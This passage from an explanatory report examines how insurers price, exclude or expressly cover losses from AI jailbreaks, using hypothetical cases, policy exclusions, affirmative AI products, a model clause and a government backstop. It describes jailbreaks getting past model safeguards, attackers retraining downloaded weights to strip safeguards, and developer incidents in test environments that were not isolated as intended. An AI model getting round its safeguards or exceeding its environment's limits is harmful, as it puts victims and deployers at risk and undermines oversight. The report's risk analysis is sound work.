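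Spreading the policies across models helps somewhat. If equal numbers of policyholders used five models with unrelated flaws, the insurer would face a $2 billion loss about once in 200 years instead of a $10 billion loss once in 1,000 years. The smaller loss would still be terrible for the insurer, but reinsurers could more plausibly absorb part of it.

The flaws may be related, though. Conley and Chang got past the safeguards of every closed model they tested at Cisco, and an attack that works on one model sometimes works on others. Global Reinsurance quotes Pocock's concern that developers are shaping their models around the same benchmarks, which "risks erasing useful differentiation between systems". An insurer could check whether each jailbreak found in one model also works on the others its policyholders use, but it would first have to know which models those are, and many deployers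 can't say.

### Why downloaded weights make accumulation worse

An insurer's losses depend as much on how long a flaw stays open as on how many policyholders share it. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, and each day a new jailbreak causes a $1 million loss at 1 per cent of those it hasn't yet affected. If the developer hosts the model and repairs it after five days, about 490 deployers will have had losses, costing the insurer about $490 million. If the deployers run their own copies and none of them installs a safer version for 60 days, about 4,500 will have had losses, costing about $4.5 billion.

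Those rates are invented, and real deployers would update at different speeds. But the developer can't make them update. It also can't recall the model, as UK AISI notes.

Updating protects only the deployer's own product. An attacker like the one in Case B could keep an old copy without safeguards and use it against manufacturers for years. Insurers normally limit a bad risk by changing the terms at the next renewal, but the attacker would still have the copy after every renewal. An insurer might have thousands of policyholders who have never used Kimi but are still exposed to it.

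Hosted models aren't clearly safer in every respect. All customers of a hosted model share the same filters, so one mistake by the host could expose all of them at once. Companies that run their own copies may have added different protections.

### Outside audits

An outside auditor could give insurers evidence that a company's safeguards were running over the past year, which a benchmark can't provide. In July, Illinois adopted a law that requires annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

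Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

Neither development helps an insurer worried about Kimi very much. Moonshot isn't one of the six companies, and Illinois might find it difficult to enforce an audit in Beijing. The bigger problem is that these audits cover developers, while many of the businesses buying insurance are deployers. A clean report on a model's developer doesn't show whether the homework company in Case A added a filter suitable for children.

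An auditor would need extensive access to a company to find out whether a control was really on. Anthropic has given that kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which it hired to investigate its four incidents independently. Under a first agreement of eight weeks, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. No insurer could pay for that much access on a policy that brings in $2,000 a year.

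Insurers could share the cost of testing AI safeguards. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped fund the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because none of them wanted to test every new electrical device alone. A shared AI laboratory could test each widely used model once and retest it whenever the developer changed it. Insurers would also get results from testers the developer wasn't paying.

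A serious objection is that insurers may end up rewarding controls that are merely easy to display. A 10 per cent discount on a $2,000 premium saves a deployer $200, which is plenty to persuade it to write a safety policy but far too little to persuade it to accept a less useful model. Developers are also tempted to put usefulness ahead of safety, on a larger scale. Hinton reports that Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises in respecting boundaries. It released the version without them, which its employees found "much more usable", and later called leaving the exercises out a mistake.

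The objection is right about paperwork, but some controls that are easy to check are also very effective. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as it intended. Anyone could have checked that in a few minutes by trying to open a website from inside. An insurer can look at a developer's inbox to see whether it answers outside reports, or ask for logs showing that a filter was on during the past year. These checks are much harder to pass with paperwork alone, though they wouldn't prove that a model can resist a determined attacker.

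The insurer also has to decide what happens when a check fails. If it can refuse the whole claim, the developer has good reason to hide the failure, and the two may end up in a dispute like Columbia's with Cottage Health. Raising the premium or retention instead would still give the developer a reason to keep its safeguards running, without making it afraid to tell the insurer when they stop.

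## Whether insurers exclude, ignore or expressly cover AI failures

Better tests would help an insurer price AI losses, but the insurer must first decide whether to cover them. It can leave AI unmentioned in its policies, exclude AI losses, or expressly cover them. The table shows how each choice would probably affect the four cases.

| | No mention of AI | AI exclusion | Affirmative AI cover |
|---|---|---|---|
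| Case A: the homework assistant | Technology E&O may cover the deployer's claim against the developer, after an argument about whether a jailbreak is an error. | A broad exclusion in the E&O policy removes the claim. One in the general liability policy changes nothing. | Covers the claim if the wording includes deliberate misuse. |
| Case B: the attack on the manufacturer | Both companies' cyber policies probably pay. | A general liability exclusion changes nothing. A broad one in a cyber policy could remove cover for either company. | Helps the developer if it covers a model's actions as well as its answers. The manufacturer still relies on its cyber policy. |
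| Case C: the injured victim | General liability may pay, if the court treats the attack as an accident. | A general liability exclusion removes the claim. | Pays only if it includes bodily injury. |
| Case D: the report with no victim | Some policies pay for outside investigators, and little else. | The developer has little to lose, except any management liability cover for the regulator's inquiry. | Pays only if it includes costs that arise before a claim. |

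One of a company's policies can exclude AI failures while another doesn't mention them and a third expressly covers them, because each policy has its own wording. Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, so a single AI loss could fall outside all of them.

### Silent AI and silent cyber

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND published on 16 September, found chiefly that most insurers' policies so far do not mention AI, or are "silent" on it. The study was the basis for the warning to brokers that Rosanes reported two days later. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, the two researchers read the forms that insurers had filed with American state regulators and identified directly from them which insurers exclude AI. They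 inferred by elimination which insurers were silent, so a buyer can't tell from that label how an insurer would treat an actual claim.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats, including jailbreaking, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It classes standard cyber and technology E&O policies as silent on jailbreaking. That fits the specimen wordings from Coalition and Corvus, under which a developer could reasonably argue for cover but could not be certain of it.

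Insurers faced a similar problem with cyberattacks. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread around the world, and the drug company Merck claimed on property policies that didn't clearly address such attacks. Its insurers relied on a war exclusion. They settled the roughly $1.4 billion dispute in January 2024, the day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was to hear it, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Meanwhile, Lloyd's had ordered insurers in its market to state, starting in 2020, whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses. Many added exclusions, and buyers turned to separate cyber policies.

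AI differs from silent cyber in a few ways. With silent cyber, the usual question was whether a computer attack had caused an ordinary loss, such as a stopped factory. Leung and colleagues point out that AI's role in a loss is often harder to identify, since it can be the cause, the tool, the product that failed or just part of the background. Among the four cases, the model is a failed product in Case A and a criminal's tool in Case C. For the manufacturer in Case B, it is little more than background, because any hacker could have caused the same shutdown. An instruction to "cover or exclude AI" would therefore mean something different in each case.

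Companies that lose AI cover also have fewer alternatives than those that lost cyber cover from their property policies. Those companies could eventually buy cyber policies with high limits, though CSIS says that market took about 20 years to mature. The specialist AI policies CSIS found have maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million per buyer.

CSIS also says that a flawed model can hit thousands of companies at once, while a data breach usually stays within one. This difference seems less convincing, because NotPetya reached many companies within hours and CSIS itself compares a model failure with the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage.

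Buyers often do well when a policy is silent on AI. In a survey by the broker Gallagher, reported in *Policy wordings written for ‘pre-AI world’*, insurance professionals said that policies had fully covered just over half of AI-related claims. Insurers have more reason to worry, because they have collected no premium for the risk. A July report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm, estimated that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that some in the industry think AIUC's warnings are overstated because it sells specialist AI insurance.

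### The ISO exclusions for general liability

Three optional endorsements from ISO, which drafts standard insurance forms in the United States, came into use in January 2026. All three exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, but they differ in the kinds of claim they remove. ISO's definition of generative AI covers any system that learns from data and produces text, images or code, which plainly includes Kimi.

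CG 40 47 is the widest endorsement. According to Agent Liability EU, an anonymous website on AI insurance, it applies to both main parts of a general liability policy. Coverage A insures bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B insures "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. A policy with this endorsement would almost certainly not cover the developer in Case C. The developer could argue that the injury arose out of the attacker's crime and that the model was only a tool, but American courts usually read "arising out of" as requiring only a loose connection.

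Leung and colleagues read the ISO forms more cautiously, counting only three of their 55 threats as clearly excluded. Jailbreaking wasn't one of them. They also say the forms could exclude much more in practice. That seems right for Case C, because the victim's whole complaint is about what the model told the attacker.

CG 40 48 removes only Coverage B, so it does not exclude the victim's injury claim in Case C. The exclusion would matter if the pupil in Case A had got the assistant to invent an accusation against a teacher, and the teacher had sued the deployer for defamation.

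CG 35 08 attaches to a separate type of policy that covers only injuries and damage from a company's products and finished work. It excludes the same injury and damage claims as CG 40 47. A developer could therefore have the milder CG 40 48 on its general liability policy and still have no cover for Case C, if that policy excludes product claims and the developer's separate products policy has CG 35 08 attached.

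None of the three affects the refunds in Case A, the cyber claims in Case B or the investigation in Case D. They also apply only if an insurer chooses to attach them. In April, Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* quoted a Gallagher broker as saying that only a few insurers were starting to do so. CSIS counted more than 60 insurance groups that had filed AI exclusions by September, most of them using the ISO forms. It also cites reporting by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. Insurers may not use the exclusions they get approved, however. AIG obtained the option and said it had no plans to exercise it.

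Verisk, ISO's parent company, confirmed in July that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents. Depending on their wording, these exclusions could affect a claim like the manufacturer's if it includes damaged machinery.

### Berkley's broader exclusion

The American insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much wider exclusion for E&O, directors' and officers', and fiduciary policies, the last of which protect people who run things like pension plans. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Underwriting Brake* (2026), the exclusion applies to every claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" developing, deploying or using AI. CSIS adds that it applies to "actual or alleged" use and to products "incorporating" AI.

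A jailbreak falls within this wording however one describes it. In Case A, the developer developed the model, the deployer deployed it and the pupil used it. The exclusion would remove cover for the schools' claim against the deployer and the deployer's claim against the developer. It would probably also remove directors' and officers' cover for the regulator's inquiry in Case D.

The word "alleged" is the most harmful to policyholders. Allegations usually help a policyholder get a legal defence, but here they can also take it away. If a school wrongly blamed AI for a human tutor's mistake, the tutoring company might have to pay its own lawyers to prove that the tutor made it.

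An AI developer is unlikely to buy an E&O policy with this exclusion, because the policy would cover almost none of the developer's work. The exclusion is a greater danger to an ordinary business that renews its usual policy and adds a chatbot six months later.

Other insurers cover AI losses, but only up to a low sublimit. In the worked example of Case A, the developer's total costs were $1.4 million and its insurer paid $1 million. With a $100,000 sublimit for AI losses, the insurer would pay $100,000 and the developer $1.3 million. A buyer who only searches the policy for exclusions could miss the sublimit.

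Estimates of how far insurers have withdrawn vary widely. CSIS reproduces a Geneva Association chart, adapted from work by the broker Aon, that sets 14 AI risks against eight common types of corporate policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Leung and colleagues found express cover in 52.7 per cent of the combinations where an insurer had taken any position. The difference is partly due to method, because Leung and colleagues included new products designed for AI and relied on insurers' public statements. They call their own figure an upper bound.

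### What affirmative AI policies pay for

Insurers rarely publish the full policy wordings for these products, so a buyer can compare their advertised terms more easily than their exclusions. The table uses details from CSIS, Leung and colleagues, and Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. The limits for Testudo and HSB are less certain because they come from Agent Insured EU (2026), another anonymous website. The last column is a judgement based on each product's advertised trigger.

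| Product | Trigger | Limit | Buyers and restrictions | Deliberate jailbreak by a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI liability | The model performs worse than its opening benchmark | Up to $25 million | Businesses that accept continuing assessments of their models | Doubtful, unless the safeguards have got worse |
| Munich Re aiSure | The model misses an agreed accuracy or error rate | Set for each guarantee | AI developers, and companies with their own internal systems | Only if the agreed measure includes resistance to attack |
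| AXA XL endorsement | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, or a breach of the EU AI Act | Depends on the cyber policy | Companies with their own generative models, not users of services such as ChatGPT | Probably not |
| Testudo AI liability | Somebody makes a claim during the policy | $9.25 million | Medium-sized and large businesses that deploy generative AI | Probably, if it leads to a lawsuit |
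| AIUC AI liability | An AI agent fails, for example by inventing facts or leaking data | Up to $50 million | Companies that meet AIUC's own safety standard, with outside tests every quarter | Probably |
| HSB AI liability | A claim for bodily injury, property damage or advertising injury | Ordinary small-business limits | Small businesses | Unclear |

Leung and colleagues class Armilla, aiSure, Testudo, AIUC, Coalition's AI endorsement and a Vouch policy for technology start-ups as expressly covering jailbreaks. However, they count a product as covering a threat if its public description is broad enough to include it, which is probably too generous for products that measure performance.

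Suppose the developer in Case A guarantees that 95 per cent of its model's answers will be correct, and Munich Re insures the guarantee. In a year the model gives a million answers and gets 97 per cent right. The pupil's jailbreak produces one terrible answer, but the insurer owes nothing unless the model gives more than 20,000 extra wrong answers. Because the guarantee covers average accuracy, it protects against a model that gradually gets worse but offers little protection against a single bad answer.

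A developer could ask for a different guarantee, for example that the model will refuse 99 per cent of harmful requests in an agreed attack test. Ordinary E&O policies tend to exclude such guarantees, so aiSure could provide cover that those policies don't. The developer would still need to persuade Munich Re that the test was good.

Testudo's policy is a better fit for the deployer in Case A, because a lawsuit triggers it. If a school sues over harmful output, that is a claim whether the model failed by itself or a pupil provoked the output. Risk & Insurance says the product also deals with bodily injury claims, which would help if the victim in Case C sued the deployer instead of the developer. But Testudo sells to businesses that deploy AI, so a developer may not be able to buy the policy.

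AXA XL's endorsement covers one kind of deliberate attack, data poisoning, in which somebody corrupts a model's training data. A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, so it would be covered only if another provision applied. The endorsement might help if the regulator in Case D were investigating a breach of the EU AI Act. The deployer in Case A couldn't use the endorsement if it built its assistant on the developer's hosted service.

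The policy from HSB, a Munich Re company, insures the kinds of harm that ISO's CG 40 47 endorsement excludes. A small deployer with that exclusion in its general liability policy might therefore be able to buy the missing cover from HSB, though Leung and colleagues found no public position from HSB on jailbreaks.

Insurers seem more willing to cover poor performance than misuse, which may not match the failures that occur. In a companion study, Leung and three colleagues looked at 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. They had found seven products that covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy, but none of the recorded incidents involved it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift may attract less press than fraud, so its absence from the reports doesn't prove that it is harmless.

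Some insurers are instead adding AI to their ordinary policies. CFC, a specialist insurer in London, did this in seven product lines in June. Its chief underwriting officer, Nick Line, said in Insurance Business' *Insurers rethink policy wording as AI risks rise* that "we see value in being explicit about how AI is treated". The wording addresses hallucinations, among other things. A buyer worried about jailbreaks would still need to ask whether it covers accurate but dangerous answers as well as false ones.

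### A clause for safety-control failure

A clause that dealt with jailbreaks directly would have to settle the questions that existing wordings leave open. In plain words, it might read like this:

1. A safeguard is any measure, described to the insurer in writing, that the policyholder or its supplier uses to stop an AI system from giving certain help or taking certain actions.
2. A safety-control failure happens when an AI system that the policyholder makes, hosts or builds into its product gives that help or takes that action. It doesn't matter whether the user had permission to use the system, caused the failure on purpose, or was another AI system.
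3. The insurer pays damages and legal costs if somebody claims against the policyholder because of the failure. This includes claims for bodily injury.
4. The insurer also pays, up to a lower limit, for outside investigators and for lawyers in a government inquiry, once the policyholder has credible evidence of a failure. Nobody needs to have made a claim.
5. The insurer doesn't pay to refund the policyholder's own fees, to improve its safeguards, or for a failure that its senior managers intended.
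6. All failures that result from the same weakness in the same model count as one event, with one retention and one limit.
7. If the policyholder receives a report of a weakness and doesn't begin to investigate within 30 days, the insurer pays only 80 per cent of any later loss from that weakness.

Item 2 refers to other AI systems because of a problem that followed the Hugging Face attack. According to CSIS, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs recommended that they check how their policies define "user". If it means only employees and contractors, an insurer might argue that the policy doesn't cover an agent's actions.

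In Case A, the clause would cover the deployer's claim against the developer without any debate about whether a jailbreak is an error. The developer's contract could still bar the claim, in which case the insurer would pay only legal fees. The deployer's own policy would pay the schools' switching costs but not their refunds. If the deployer had told its insurer only about filters for violence, and the pupil made the assistant produce sexual content, no listed safeguard would have failed, so the clause might not apply under Item 1. The policyholder therefore has good reason to describe its safeguards broadly, while the insurer has good reason to insist on detail.

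The clause would also cover the manufacturer's claim in Case B, because item 2 includes actions. The developer's cyber policy would probably apply as well, so the two policies would need to specify which pays first. Coverage is less clear if the attacker downloads the weights and retrains the model to remove its safeguards, because the developer made the system but that copy no longer has the safeguard. A fair version of the clause might cover the developer for jailbreaks of the model as released and exclude versions that someone else has retrained. Even for this narrower coverage, a developer of open-weight models would probably pay more.

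The developer in Case C would no longer have to show that a deliberate attack was an accident. But cover for bodily injury isn't enough if the policy excludes biological weapons elsewhere, so the clause would have to state whether that exclusion applies. An insurer could reasonably keep the exclusion for mass-casualty attacks and drop it for a single poisoning.

The clause makes the most difference in Case D. Suppose the developer spends $150,000 on outside investigators, $250,000 on lawyers and $200,000 on its engineers' repairs, with a retention of $50,000. The insurer would pay $350,000 of the $600,000 if the lower limit was high enough. A developer that ignored the original report for five weeks would also lose a fifth of its cover if a deployer later sued. It would receive $1.6 million on the $2 million claim in the earlier renewal example. This penalty is substantial but much smaller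 than losing the whole policy, so the developer has less reason to hide the report.

The main problem with item 4 is that researchers can jailbreak almost any model if they keep trying. A developer could receive credible evidence of a new failure every week and send its insurer the investigators' bill each time. The insurer would need a yearly cap on these costs, and perhaps a rule that the failure must be serious. Items 1 to 3 are easier to insure because lawsuits are much less common than jailbreaks.

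### Whether exclusions are prudent

The first argument against exclusions is that companies want the cover. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), published by the Geneva Association, reports a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than 90 per cent said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. An extra 10 per cent may not be enough, because it adds only $2,000 to a $20,000 premium, and the doubtful insurer in the earlier pricing example needed $5,000. Companies that had already had serious AI incidents also tended to want the insurance more, and an insurer that attracted mainly those companies would lose money.

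CSIS makes the strongest argument about harm. It says that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is "effectively prohibited", because customers often refuse to deal with an uninsured supplier. Its main example is from 2012, when Western sanctions cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and exports fell sharply. On this view, insurers are now regulating AI by withdrawing coverage, when they could have covered companies that met certain conditions. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* likewise argues that insurers should require testing and incident planning rather than exclude AI.

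The tanker comparison is weak because ports require ships to have insurance, while few laws require it for chatbots. CSIS also reports that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Neither company stopped work. The argument applies better to a small deployer, such as the homework company, if schools won't sign a contract without proof of insurance.

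Insurers have a reasonable case for excluding AI, because covering a risk they can't price risks money they may need for other policyholders' claims. Jia and colleagues found that generative AI violated three of nine traditional conditions for insurability: the largest possible loss is too big, the average loss is too big, and the buyer knows much more about the risk than the insurer does. A policy limit can contain the first two problems for any single policy, but the third is harder to solve because the insurer can't easily see which safeguards a deployer has switched on.

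An exclusion can also lead to better cover. CSIS quotes two American law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who think that worries about AI's insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyber. But insurance doesn't automatically make companies safer. CSIS also discusses Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price instead of demanding good security, and arguably helped to finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms.

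A developer without insurance has to pay for its own mistakes, which should make it more careful, but only if it has the money to pay. A small deployer facing a $3 million injury claim would go bankrupt, leaving the victim with most of the loss. Exclusions therefore improve incentives most for large developers, which can pay claims without insurance, and do the most harm to people hurt by small companies' products.

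These arguments support narrow exclusions much better than they support Berkley's broad one. An insurer can't easily justify refusing a claim merely because someone alleged that AI was involved. CSIS wants state regulators to agree on how broad the standard exclusions should be. It also wants them to set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI, excludes it or doesn't mention it. Leung and colleagues recommend a similar rule. Some insurers would respond with new exclusions, but buyers would at least learn about them before a loss.

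### A government backstop

Some losses may be too large for private insurers because one flawed model could affect thousands of policyholders. AIUC's July report describes a hypothetical AI catastrophe that causes about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The same report, in GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argues that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if they coordinated.

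CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop to pay for catastrophic losses that the industry couldn't cover. It prefers the model of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents, to the existing American terrorism insurance scheme. Under Price-Anderson, an operator's own insurance pays first. All operators then contribute to a shared pool after the accident, and the government backs both. For AI, the July report suggested about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions. With a $20 billion pool, a $30 billion loss would cost private insurers $500 million, the pool $20 billion and taxpayers $9.5 billion.

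The usual objection to a government backstop is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. The July report warned that the terrorism scheme works as a subsidy in practice, and Leung and colleagues rated a government backstop highest for moral hazard among the six structures they compared. A backstop would reduce a developer's share of the losses from a possible disaster, so the developer would have less reason to give up revenue by delaying a model for another month of safety testing.

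The shared pool is a partial answer, because if every large developer has to pay for one developer's catastrophe, each has a reason to press the others for better safeguards. But CSIS overstates its case when it says that a backstop that never triggers "would cost nothing". A free guarantee has value from the start, because it lets insurers charge less and developers take more risk. The government would need to charge for the guarantee to avoid this.

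A nuclear scheme also depends on knowing who the operators are. CSIS acknowledges that AI is different because it has a few model makers and a vast number of users. Open-weight models make the problem worse. A company in Moonshot's position could publish a model from Beijing and never contribute to an American pool, yet the pool could have to pay for losses caused by a jailbreak of that model. Congress could charge the American hosting companies instead, but it would collect nothing from a criminal running a private copy.

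None of the four cases would come close to triggering a backstop. Leung and colleagues expect other arrangements first, such as businesses keeping a backup model or companies in one industry forming a mutual insurer. CSIS also puts the backstop last, after a national database of AI incidents, because Congress can't sensibly set the thresholds without data on losses. It also recommends having licensed outside organisations verify companies' safeguards. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed that idea, paid for the CSIS study. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would shop around for a lenient verifier, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.
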